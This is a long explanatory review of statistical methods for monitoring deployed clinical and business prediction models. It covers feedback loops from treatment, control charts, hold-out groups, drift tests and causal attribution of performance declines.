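*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem using a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return within 30 days of discharge. The doctor sees the prediction, then either books a follow-up appointment for five days later or sends the patient home without one.

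### Why observed accuracy misleads

Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 60% of whom would return without follow-up. Doctors book follow-up for 80 of the 100, chosen regardless of risk, and it cuts their chance of returning to 30%. Of these 80 patients, 24 return, as do 12 of the other 20. With 36 returns in total, the model seems to have been right about 36% of the flagged patients instead of 60%. More effective follow-up would make the model look less accurate still.

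The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who return, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't. When follow-up prevents returns, it lowers the observed positive predictive value and raises the observed negative predictive value. For example, if 10 of 100 unflagged patients would return without follow-up, and follow-up prevents two of these returns, the observed negative predictive value is 92% instead of 90%.

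In this example, the hospital could count only the patients without follow-up, since 12 of those 20 return, which is 60%. This count becomes misleading when doctors consider risk in choosing whom to follow up, as they usually do. Suppose half of the flagged patients have an 80% risk, the other half have a 40% risk, and doctors can tell them apart. They book follow-up for all 50 high-risk patients and 30 of the others. The remaining 20 all have a 40% risk, so the model again looks worse than it is.

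What the hospital needs is the model's standalone performance, meaning how accurate its predictions are under a specified treatment, free of distortion from actions the model itself prompted. For predictive values, this is

P(Y(a) = v | ŷ(X, a) = v)

Y(a) is the patient's outcome under treatment a, where a is 1 with follow-up and 0 without. The model's yes-or-no prediction of that outcome for a patient with features X is ŷ(X, a). Setting v to 1 (a return) gives the positive predictive value, and setting it to 0 gives the negative predictive value. With two treatments there are four values, and the 60% in the example is the positive predictive value without follow-up.

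Standalone performance doesn't measure whether the model helps anyone. If doctors stopped reading the predictions, standalone performance would stay the same, but patients would lose any benefit from the model. Feng and colleagues note that measuring the effect on patients would require a different kind of randomisation.

### Three criteria

Feng and colleagues compare three criteria for deciding when performance has become unacceptable. The first requires each of the four average predictive values to stay above a threshold. This criterion is easy to interpret because hospitals often approve a model on the basis of the same averages. But an average can hide a large decline in a small group. If the positive predictive value falls from 60% to 40% among a tenth of the flagged patients, the overall value falls only to 58%.

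A stricter criterion sets thresholds for particular subgroups, such as age groups. The hospital then has to choose the right groups in advance and collect enough data to set a threshold for each. It also runs more tests, so it must require stronger evidence from each to avoid extra false alarms.

The strictest criterion is that the model must not be overconfident about any type of patient. For a tolerance δ, it requires

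s × (predicted risk − true risk) ≤ δ

where s is +1 if the predicted risk is above 50% and −1 otherwise. A prediction of 80% for patients whose true risk is 65% is overconfident by 15 points, and so is a prediction of 20% when the true risk is 35%. The criterion works in one direction only. A prediction of 80% passes if the true risk is 95%, although the model is just as far off. An alarm can also come from a very small group, or from a model that was badly calibrated from the start.

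### Randomised and observational data

The hospital can check each criterion with data from doctors' ordinary decisions or from patients whose follow-up it assigns at random, which makes six procedures. (OPAB, described earlier, randomises the prediction instead of the treatment.)

For the first two criteria, the hospital weights patients as in off-policy evaluation. If a flagged patient has a 20% chance of no follow-up, each patient without it counts as five, and the 12 returns count as 60 per 100. The hospital knows these chances if the data is randomised. Otherwise it must estimate them during a preliminary period after deployment, when it only studies how doctors respond to the model. The weighted results are unreliable without overlap, which means that similar patients sometimes get follow-up and sometimes don't. A more accurate model worsens this problem because doctors follow it more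 consistently.

Checking for overconfidence doesn't require weights, because it compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the treatment that patient received. In the first example, an accurate model would predict a 30% risk with follow-up and 60% without, so it would predict 24 + 12 = 36 returns, which matches the actual number.

| Criterion | Data | What it assumes about treatment | Preparation |
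|---|---|---|---|
| Average values | Randomised | Overlap | None |
| Average values | Observational | Overlap, and records of everything that affects both treatment and outcome | Preliminary period |
| Subgroup values | Randomised | Overlap | Choice of subgroups and thresholds |
| Subgroup values | Observational | Overlap, and the same complete records | Preliminary period, subgroups and thresholds |
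| No overconfidence | Randomised | Nothing | Choice of subgroups and tolerance |
| No overconfidence | Observational | The same complete records | Choice of subgroups and tolerance |

### Control charts

Monitoring repeats a test many times, which makes false alarms more likely. A hospital that ran an ordinary test at the 5% level every month would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in two years, if the monthly results were independent.

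A control chart deals with this by plotting a running statistic and raising an alarm when it crosses a limit. All six procedures use a type called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". Suppose the positive predictive value should be at least 60%. The chart adds 0.6 for every flagged patient who doesn't return and subtracts 0.4 for every one who does. At 60%, these amounts balance on average. If the true value falls to 50%, the sum rises by an average of 0.1 per flagged patient, so with a limit of 20 the alarm comes after about 200 flagged patients. The chart starts the sum at whichever past date makes it largest, so years of good results can't offset a recent decline.

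The detection delay is the number of patients between the change and the alarm. Raising the limit to 40 would make false alarms rarer but double the delay to about 400 patients. Feng and colleagues emphasize speed because monitoring is meant to limit patients' exposure to a faulty model as well as to measure its performance.

A chart can't correct a biased input. If the hospital entered the observed returns from the first example, the sum would rise by 0.24 per patient and cross the limit of 20 after about 83 patients, even if nothing were wrong with the model.

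### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues simulated a model whose performance declined after 500 patients. The decline affected outcomes either with or without follow-up. It affected all patients, a subgroup that the hospital was monitoring (40% of patients), or one that matched no monitored subgroup (35%). Risks changed by 10 or 20 percentage points. In each of these 12 settings, they compared the six procedures and a naive one that split patients by treatment but did not correct for how doctors had chosen the treatment. They set the limits to allow a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

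The naive procedure was the fastest when the decline affected everyone, partly because the observed positive predictive value had already dropped when doctors began to use the model. In other settings it was among the slowest.

Of the other procedures, the check for overconfidence consistently detected the decline best. Its advantage tended to be larger when the decline was small or affected fewer patients. The second-best procedure monitored either average or subgroup values, depending on how widespread the decline was and whether it fell within a monitored subgroup.

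Randomised data did not always help. Doctors in the simulation followed the model closely and gave most patients no follow-up. Randomisation gave more patients follow-up, so it sped up detection when outcomes with follow-up had changed and slowed it when outcomes without follow-up had changed. The overconfidence check gave similar results with randomised and observational data. Feng and colleagues therefore consider that check, with observational data, a reasonable choice for this hospital, though the hospital may have to recalibrate the model first.

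The simulations probably make this choice look better than it would in practice. Every simulated decline moved the true risks towards 50%, a change that makes predictions overconfident. The simulated doctors also had no private information about their patients, so the observational procedures were not tested on incomplete records. Other biases can arise too. For example, an earlier high-risk prediction may make a hospital more likely to readmit an emergency patient, which helps produce the outcome used to check that prediction.

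### Monitoring only untreated patients

Many medical models predict only the risk under standard care, so a hospital might monitor only the patients who got no extra treatment. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) prove that this can work if the hospital tracks the outcome rate at each level of predicted risk and one of two conditions holds.

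One condition is that, among patients with the same prediction, treatment doesn't depend on the patient's true risk. The other allows treatment to depend on true risk, provided the resulting bias stays constant. In the example where doctors could recognise high-risk patients, the return rate was 40% among untreated patients and would have been 60% if nobody had been treated. If that gap stays at 20 points, a 10-point change in the true rate also appears as a 10-point change among untreated patients, so the alarm is valid even though the measured rate is too low. The gap could change if doctors came to distrust the model and relied more on their own judgement. In the worst case the paper simulated, this reduced the chance of detecting a decline by 30%.

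When doctors trust a model too much, monitoring can also take longer to detect that patients' risks have changed. In a simulation where doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, few high-risk patients were left to monitor. Detection took much longer if the risks had changed mostly in that group, but it was not delayed if they had changed equally at both ends of the risk scale.

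Retraining also delays alarms, sometimes because it fixes the model. After a large simulated change, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients. After a smaller one, the model often recovered before the chart had enough evidence to trigger an alarm, and fewer than half of the runs ended in one. The test is valid only if the hospital uses separate patients for retraining and monitoring.

The team also applied the method to 2,434 surgical records from a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicted nausea after surgery. They trained the model on data up to May 2019, froze it and started the chart in December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, although the statistic had been rising since May of that year. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, so a real shift is plausible. But the team had set the false-alarm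 probability at 20%, so one alarm is only moderate evidence of a shift. A version they retrained after every ten patients raised no alarm, though its chart started only in October 2020.

### Hold-out patients

A hold-out group of the kind Liley and colleagues suggested is a more dependable source of clean data. Doctors can give these patients any available treatment but decide without seeing a score, so the model can't affect their outcomes. Developers can use the group's data to train the next version and check the current one. If the hospital chooses the group at random, comparing the group's outcomes with everyone else's also shows whether the model benefits patients.

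Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, say that patients who were scored but not treated are no substitute for a hold-out group of unscored patients, because the score influenced who went untreated. Scores can also affect the care of patients in a real hold-out group, since a doctor who learns from the scores which kinds of patients are at risk may apply that knowledge to unscored patients.

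The cost is that these patients miss any benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost for N patients, n of them in the hold-out group, as

n × k₁ + (N − n) × k₂(n)

where k₁ is the average cost per patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost with a score trained on n patients. Suppose a score helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Without the score, 2.2% of women develop the condition. With a score trained on n women, the rate is 2% plus 0.5/n, so more training data lowers it slightly. For 400,000 pregnancies, these invented rates give the following numbers of cases.

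| Women held out | Cases among them | Cases among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 44 | 8,060 | 8,104 |
| 10,000 | 220 | 7,820 | 8,040 |
| 50,000 | 1,100 | 7,004 | 8,104 |

Holding out 8,000 women too few is as bad here as holding out 40,000 too many, which fits the paper's advice to err on the large side. The best size grows only with the square root of the population, so four times as many pregnancies would double it to 20,000.

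For a real pre-eclampsia score that developers would refit every five years, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate a best size of 10,271 out of about 400,000 pregnancies, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313. Both figures are rough because the team had to use synthetic data in place of the original records. The calculation also multiplies the risk of women who take aspirin by 0.37, although according to the paper's own source, aspirin lowers the risk to 63% of its untreated level.

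A group large enough for retraining a model may still be too small for detecting problems quickly. If 10,000 women were spread evenly over five years, there would be about four cases of pre-eclampsia a month at these rates.

### Is it ethical to withhold a score?

Doctors would normally be obliged to consider a useful score if one is available, but a hold-out group denies some patients that help for the benefit of others. Randomised trials are usually justified by real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that this justification isn't available once a score has proved useful.

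Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that every alternative also harms patients. A score that is never updated becomes less accurate as medicine and the population change, and a naively updated score can underestimate the risk of those who most need help. A hold-out group confines the harm to a few people, whereas an inaccurate score affects everyone. To support this, they prove that, under their assumptions, the excess harm from either alternative grows in proportion to the population, but with a well-chosen hold-out group it grows only with the population to the power of two thirds. If the population became eight times as large, the excess harm would rise about eightfold under either alternative and about fourfold with the hold-out group.

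Whether it is justifiable to withhold scores from a hold-out group depends on how much harm an individual could suffer. Chislett and colleagues find this easier to defend for SPARRA, a Scottish score that family doctors use to see who might need emergency hospital admission within a year, because the danger is rarely immediate and the score is one consideration among many. They reject a hold-out group for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates a hospital patient's risk every 15 minutes, because a missed alert could be fatal. But an inaccurate sepsis score is also very dangerous, so a hold-out group is hardest to justify where keeping the model accurate matters most.

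Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them might work poorly for everyone else. Randomising whole hospitals or regions gives neighbours the same care but makes care depend on where people live. Modelling the treatment explicitly might avoid the need for a hold-out group, but Chislett and colleagues say that no part of the health system yet keeps the detailed records this requires.

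### Tests for input drift

Most hospitals have neither randomised treatment nor a hold-out group. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Outcomes can also take weeks or years to arrive, so many monitoring methods don't use them.

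The simplest of these methods compare recent inputs with older ones. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested this approach on records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. They checked whether the outputs of a model that predicts death within two weeks differed between recent and earlier patients. The method detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. After those changes, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

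The method found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. Either the switch was harmless or the method missed its effect. Averaging over a long period can hide a short disturbance. The method found no overall shift for the pandemic, but it did find one in April 2020 when applied to 14-day windows.

Subasri and colleagues then retrained the model whenever the test detected drift, and report that this raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with a frozen model. Such a large gain is hard to believe. The AUC can't exceed 1, so the frozen model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance, yet the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in each disease group for which the paper gives figures.

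Input tests also flag harmless shifts. If a hospital begins to admit more young adults and the model works well for them, the inputs shift but the predictions stay good. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review of AI for analysing tissue samples, warns that recalibrating a model for a change in disease rates can make its probabilities worse if only the mix of patients has changed.

An input test can also miss a real change, which is a more serious error. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can't be identified without outcome data. Fybish and Susnjak point out that successful follow-up of flagged patients causes such a change. Because the inputs stay the same, an input test would detect neither this change nor a later failure of follow-up.

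### Estimating performance without outcomes

Other methods estimate how accurate a model is on new cases instead of only looking for change. One reweights old cases with known outcomes so that they resemble the new ones. Suppose a model is right for 90% of younger patients and 70% of older ones. If older patients rise from 50% to 80% of admissions, its estimated accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such estimates usually assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If a new treatment changed that relation, the estimate would still be 74%, even if the model's actual accuracy were different.

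The old outcomes may depend on past decisions. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) corrects for both this and a change in the mix of patients to predict how a model will perform at a new site. On intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that made only one correction or combined two standard corrections. The method assumes that the recorded features explain whose outcomes are known, so, like other observational methods, it can be wrong when doctors act on something the records omit.

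*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) estimates performance under gradual change by linking each batch of unlabelled cases to the one before, back to the labelled training data. It also measures the uncertainty of that estimate, which helps a team with a small budget decide when and where to collect real outcomes.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to avoid alarms about harmless shifts. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

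1. Train a model with many plausible versions of its last layer, all of which fit the training data.
2. On normal data, record how often the version that disagrees most with the main prediction does so. Repeat this on many samples to learn the usual range.
3. On new data, compute the same figure and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 95% of the recorded ones.

The idea is that versions which agreed on familiar cases will disagree where the training data don't determine the answer, and that the model is likely to fail on those cases. Nguyen and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the shift, that the method detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones. But it too uses only inputs. If the same kinds of patients keep arriving while their outcomes change, the versions disagree no more than before.

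Developers sometimes use a second AI model to judge the output of systems that write text. The judge's scores stand in for missing outcomes, but the judge can also change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already assessed, which can reveal such changes. Fixed cases can't show whether the judge is still reliable for today's patients, so clinicians should also review new cases. If the judge can block outputs, these reviews should include blocked outputs.

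### Sequential tests

D3M's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single check, so a team that ran it daily would get, on average, a false alarm about every 20 days. Sequential tests control the risk of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a sequential test that works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

For each new case, the method measures the prediction error and finds the share of reference cases with a larger error. This share, p, is a conformal p-value. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the model gets worse, small values become more common. A gambler who starts with $1 and bets on small values multiplies their money by 1.5 − p after each case. A first p of 0.1 would turn the $1 into $1.40, and a first p of 0.9 would turn it into 60 cents.

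While nothing has changed, the stake stays the same on average, which makes it a martingale. The chance that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c, however long the game lasts. An alarm at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false. If the model deteriorated so much that every p fell between 0 and 0.5, the gambler would reach $100 after about 21 cases. (The actual method spreads its bets, because it doesn't know in advance which values will become common.)

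An ordinary conformal martingale also raises alarms about harmless shifts. Prinster and colleagues therefore give more weight to reference cases that resemble the new ones. For example, if a hospital using a sepsis model admits more young adults, who were common in the training data, the weights adapt and no alarm follows. If patients become much older than any in the training data, or a new strain makes children unusually ill, the weights can't compensate and the martingale starts to grow toward an alarm. In an experiment on medical spending, the ordinary martingale raised alarms after a shift that did not reduce reliability, while the weighted one did not.

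They also measured the delay after harmful changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The alternative in the table tracks how often the true value falls outside the model's prediction interval. The strict setting limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The looser setting allows an average of one false alarm per 20,000 cases.

| Average delay in cases | Martingale, strict | Alternative, strict | Martingale, looser | Alternative, looser |
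|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was three to five times as fast under the strict setting. Its advantage was much smaller under the looser setting, and it had none on the bicycle data.

Unlike input tests and D3M, this method needs outcomes, so an alarm about 30-day returns can't come until at least some of the 30 days have passed. The guarantee also requires that new cases not depend on the order of earlier cases, though they may depend on which cases came before. The first four versions of the paper left out this condition. A system that developers keep retraining on its latest cases could violate it.

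For the readmission model, the larger problem is that the method does not correct for treatment. If the reference cases date from before deployment, the bets start to win as soon as follow-up prevents readmissions, and the hospital gets an alarm because the model is working. Reference cases from after deployment avoid that alarm, but the chart then tests whether the combined result of the model, the doctors and the follow-up has stayed the same. If the model became less accurate while follow-up became more effective, the two changes could partly cancel out and delay the alarm.

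## How can the cause of a change in performance be found?

An alarm shows that performance has probably changed, but not why. The right repair depends on the cause, and four causes are common:

- A different mix of cases. If the old data include enough of the cases that have become common, the team can give them more weight and refit the model. Otherwise it has to collect new data.
- A changed relation between inputs and outcomes. Old records are then a poor guide, so the team needs recent outcomes or a new input that accounts for the change.
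- A model update. The team can return to the previous version while it investigates.
- An upstream data fault. Engineers have to repair the data pipeline, and retraining may make matters worse.

A data fault can look like a change in the mix of cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One week, recorded listening falls. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or their behaviour may be unchanged and the software may have entered zeros because it failed to match listening records to accounts. Retraining on the false zeros would weaken the model's link between inactivity and leaving. Once engineers repaired the fault, the model would underestimate the risk that truly inactive subscribers will leave.

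An update is the easiest cause to check, because the team can run both versions on the same recent cases. If outcomes haven't arrived yet, *TRACE* (2026) gives an upper bound on how much replacing a model changes the error on the original kind of data. The bound depends partly on how much the two versions' outputs differ, and it assumes that only the mix of inputs has shifted.

### Dividing a fall in accuracy

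Suppose a model's overall accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, and its cases fall into two groups.

| | Group A: share | Group A: accuracy | Group B: share | Group B: accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75% | 95% | 25% | 75% | 90% |
| After | 50% | 93% | 50% | 75% | 84% |

The mix has shifted towards the harder group, and the model has also become less accurate on group A. An evaluator can separate the effects of these two changes by applying one at a time, but the estimated effect of each depends on which one the evaluator applies first.

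| Order | Overall accuracy at each step | Points due to the mix | Points due to accuracy within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 90% → 85% → 84% | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy first | 90% → 88.5% → 84% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Average of the two | | 4.75 | 1.25 |

The orders give different results because A's 2-point drop lowers overall performance by 1.5 points when A makes up 75% of cases, but by only 1 point when it makes up half. The Shapley method, which comes from a 1953 rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. The shares always add up to the total change, and a factor that did not change gets zero. The method takes a lot of work with many factors, since ten of them give 1,024 combinations to evaluate.

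In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026), a team at Amazon argues that the Shapley method is wrong to average over every order of changes, because some orders are causally impossible. The team explains changes in business figures such as revenue. If price affects the number of units sold, they change the price first, then count only the change in sales that the new price doesn't explain. In simulations where both factors changed, their method came closer to the true contributions, but they defined those contributions by the same order. The other order isn't obviously impossible, because an arrow from price to sales in a causal graph means only that sales respond to price, not that pricing had to change before anything else about sales did.

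*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which is about checking credit-risk models, also starts by testing whether a different mix of borrowers explains a decline in performance. It attributes the rest of the decline to the model, though some of that could come from a data fault.

A team can choose a repair better by calculating how much performance would recover if the team fixed one thing and left everything else as it is now. Restoring A's accuracy to 95% would raise overall accuracy from 84% to 85%, and returning to the old mix would raise it to 88.5%. These gains of 1 and 4.5 points differ from the Shapley shares because the shares divide up a past loss and don't forecast what a repair would achieve.

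A change in accuracy within groups can also have several causes. The cases in group A may have become harder, their outcomes may follow a new pattern, or, in a hospital, doctors may have begun to act on the predictions. Finding out which requires breaking the change down further.

### Comparing cases that both periods share

When a system has many inputs, nobody can list all the groups, and some kinds of case appear in only one period. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore look for a changed relation only among cases that are reasonably common in both. Their method constructs a shared mix in which a case with inputs x has a weight proportional to

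p_old(x) × p_new(x) / [p_old(x) + p_new(x)]

Here p_old and p_new are how common such cases were in each period. In the example, the shared mix is 64% group A and 36% group B. The model would have been right on 87.9% of it before and on 86.6% now, so the 6-point fall has three parts:

1. From the old mix to the shared mix (90% to 87.9%), 2.1 points. This part comes from familiar cases that are harder and have become more common.
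2. From the old relation to the new one on the shared mix (87.9% to 86.6%), 1.3 points.
3. From the shared mix to the new mix (86.6% to 84%), 2.6 points. This part comes from cases that were rare or absent in the old data.

The team trains a second model to tell old cases from new ones and calculates the weights from its probabilities. The team needs outcomes from both periods, but fewer new outcomes than it would need to train a replacement for the original model.

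Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew what had caused each change in performance.

| Shift | Main finding | Repair | Accuracy on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| From West Virginia to Maryland, with education left out of the inputs | Changed relation | Add education | 61% → 70% |
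| From people aged 25 or under to everyone | Rare or unseen cases | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| From data with too many people aged 25 or under to everyone | Changed mix, with more of the loss on familiar cases | Reweight the old data | 69% → 80% |

The method identified the right kind of shift each time, and the matching repair worked. The table doesn't show that other repairs would have failed.

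The Maryland case also shows that a relation can appear to change because the data omit a relevant input. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment. Because the inputs left out education, this difference in the population looked like a different relation between the remaining inputs and employment. A hospital that finds a changed relation should therefore ask which unrecorded feature of its patients might have shifted.

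### Attribution over a causal graph

Cai and colleagues' method doesn't name the variable responsible. To do that, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use a causal graph. Each variable in it has a mechanism, which is the probability of its values given its direct causes. The probability of a whole case is the product of the mechanisms:

P(case) = P(variable 1 | its direct causes) × P(variable 2 | its direct causes) × …

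An evaluator can replace some mechanisms with their new versions and keep the others as they were. No data come from such a combination, so the evaluator estimates the model's error by reweighting the old cases. For each replaced mechanism, the evaluator divides the case's probability under the new version by its probability under the old one. The case's weight is the product of these ratios. After estimating the error for every combination of old and new mechanisms, the evaluator uses the Shapley method to divide the total change in error among the mechanisms.

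This requires strong assumptions. The graph must be correct, the data must include every variable in it, and the mechanisms must be able to change independently. The old data must also overlap with the new.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on 250 patients from the South. They had left many older patients out of the training data to create one known shift. The method attributed about 30% of the increase in error to age. When they added older Midwestern patients and retrained, performance in the South improved by 10.8%, more than after retraining on the merged data or on the few southern patients alone. But they had no known answer to check the other 70% against.

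The main objection is that a mistake in the graph leads to a mistake in the attribution. In the pneumonia outbreak described earlier, the disease becomes far more common, while coughing stays as common as before both among patients who have it and among those who don't. If the arrow runs from disease to cough, only one mechanism has changed, and the team just needs to correct the disease rate. If the team draws the arrow from cough to disease, it finds two changes. Coughing has risen from 10% to 14% of patients, and a coughing patient is now far more likely to have pneumonia. The team could mistake the second change for a new relation between cough and disease, and collect data it doesn't need.

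Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. Only the relation between input and outcome had changed, but a graph with the arrow reversed attributed the change in performance to two mechanisms. The shares add up to the total whichever graph the team uses, so a correct sum does not show that the graph is correct. Observational data alone generally cannot establish which way an arrow points either.

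Small samples are another problem. Zhou and colleagues, who include two developers of the original graph method, found it unreliable with 30 days of data even when the graph was correct. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, applied the approach to software that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans from 53 patients. When the test used a different expert's outlines, the method attributed an average loss of 7.4% to annotation and 1.6% to the images. When it used scans from a different centre, the figures were 2.6% and 6.5%. In both cases the method attributed the larger loss to the expected cause, but the spread around every average was larger than the average, so a single result could easily point to the wrong cause.

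### Testing explanations without a graph

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that doesn't need a detailed causal graph because it tests explanations for the loss instead of dividing the loss among causes. SHIFT first tests whether any sizeable subgroup has lost more accuracy than a set tolerance because of a change in the mix of cases or in the relation between inputs and outcome. If so, it tests whether a shift in just a few variables would explain the loss. It keeps every explanation that the data can't reject, so several wrong ones may remain when the dataset is small, and a person still has to investigate.

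A model for predicting hospital readmission lost 6.1% in accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. The loss was 15.4% in a subgroup containing 42% of the new patients. SHIFT's leading explanation, both for the effect of the changed patient mix and for the changed relation between inputs and readmission, was the number of earlier emergency visits. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected the error, which retraining would not have done, the changed mix no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

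In another case, a model that predicts who has public health insurance was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. An update limited to the affected subgroup and the demographic variables that SHIFT had identified raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.75. Full retraining raised it to 0.73 but made predictions worse for some people. The intervals for 0.75 and 0.73 overlap, so the advantage of the limited update is uncertain.

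### From an alarm to the team responsible

In a company, a fault may start several systems away from the alarm. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose a set of linked causal graphs that cover the software as well as the outside world. In their example, one model predicts which customers will leave, staff decide whom to contact, and a second model ranks the offers to send. If the rankings shift, the search has three steps:

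1. Route the alarm. A simple map shows only the output of each subsystem. If the choice of customers has changed but the predictions behind it have not, the alarm goes to the team that makes that choice.
2. Localise the fault. A detailed map of that subsystem includes conditions such as the model version, parsing errors and the age of the data. If one of these explains the shift, the search ends.
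3. Look outside. If the shift was already present in the first data to enter the pipeline, the team checks known external causes, such as a service outage. If none fits, the cause remains undetermined.

The maps use an existing attribution method at each step, so they share its weaknesses. They also require records that connect each raw input to the prediction and decision it led to, but current tools mostly track whole tables or columns. Leest and colleagues propose the maps but report no experiments.

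*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, by the same team, tests a related idea. The method reproduces a known fault in old data whose outcomes are known, for example by deleting ages at the rate at which they are now missing. It then reweights the cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the fault didn't affect, and scores the model on them. A second run with one fault repaired estimates the gain from that repair.

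Assuming the wrong source of a change can produce larger errors than assuming that performance stayed the same. When subscribers really listened less, reweighting alone estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with an average error of 0.01. When the listening records had failed to match, reweighting alone had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. On a benchmark of 12 datasets with missing values, accuracy estimates were off by 3.4 points when assuming no change, 2.6 with reweighting alone and 1.7 with the full method.

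The size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. In one week of the streaming example, user profiles were missing for many subscribers, but restoring them would hardly have helped. An error in converting payment types mattered more. In another week, updating stale listening data would have lowered the F1 score. These faults were simulated, and the main tests assumed that engineers had already identified all of them. In one week, the method also missed a sharp decline that none of the simulated faults had caused.

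### When causes run in a circle

The product formula requires a graph without loops, but many of the systems in earlier sections contain loops. Predictions affect treatment, treatment affects outcomes, and outcomes become the training data for the next model. If the graph has one node per variable, each of these variables is a cause of all the others, so tracing a change upstream never reaches a first cause.

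The solution is to give each variable a separate node for each period:

model 1 → prediction 1 → treatment 1 → outcome 1 → model 2 → prediction 2 → treatment 2 → outcome 2

If a causal graph shows each period separately, a feedback loop becomes a sequence, because nothing in a later period can affect an earlier one. As *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains, such a graph can represent two series that influence each other without containing a cycle.

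In the earlier example of retraining on treated patients, version 2 learned from patients whom doctors had treated because of version 1. It therefore predicted a low risk, doctors stopped the treatment, and complications rose from 20% to 50%. An analyst who compares only patient features and outcomes in the two periods finds that the same kinds of patients now have a different risk, so the relation between features and outcomes seems to have changed. The usual response is to retrain on the latest data, which would continue the cycle. With the time-indexed graph, the analyst can see that the model changed and that doctors applied the same rule in both periods.

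This diagnosis depends on data that many organisations lack:

- the model version behind each prediction, and the dates of its training data
- the time at which someone saw the prediction, what that person then did, and when the outcome occurred
- overlap between treated and untreated patients under comparable conditions.

The last item is easy to overlook. Doctors treated everyone in the first period and no one in the second, so comparing those periods alone can't show whether the rate rose because treatment stopped or because of some new danger. The records from before version 1, when untreated patients also had a 50% risk, make the lack of treatment the better explanation. Without them, the hospital would need to randomly choose some patients to treat to find out.

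The records must also be frequent enough to separate cause from effect. If a hospital stores only monthly totals, its records can't show that a prediction came before the treatment it prompted in the same month. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) cites a 1976 result that adding up data over longer periods can make a one-way influence look like a two-way one. *seq2cause* (2026) notes that events often appear simultaneous only because a system logs them in batches. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, found that both older and newer methods for inferring causal graphs are sensitive to how often the data were sampled.

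Finer time steps increase the number of combinations in the Shapley method. Five mechanisms give 32 combinations, but the same five over four periods give more than a million. Analysts can reduce this number by assuming that a mechanism stays the same from one period to the next, as *CITS* (2025) does for recordings of brain activity, but that assumption is in doubt after an alarm.

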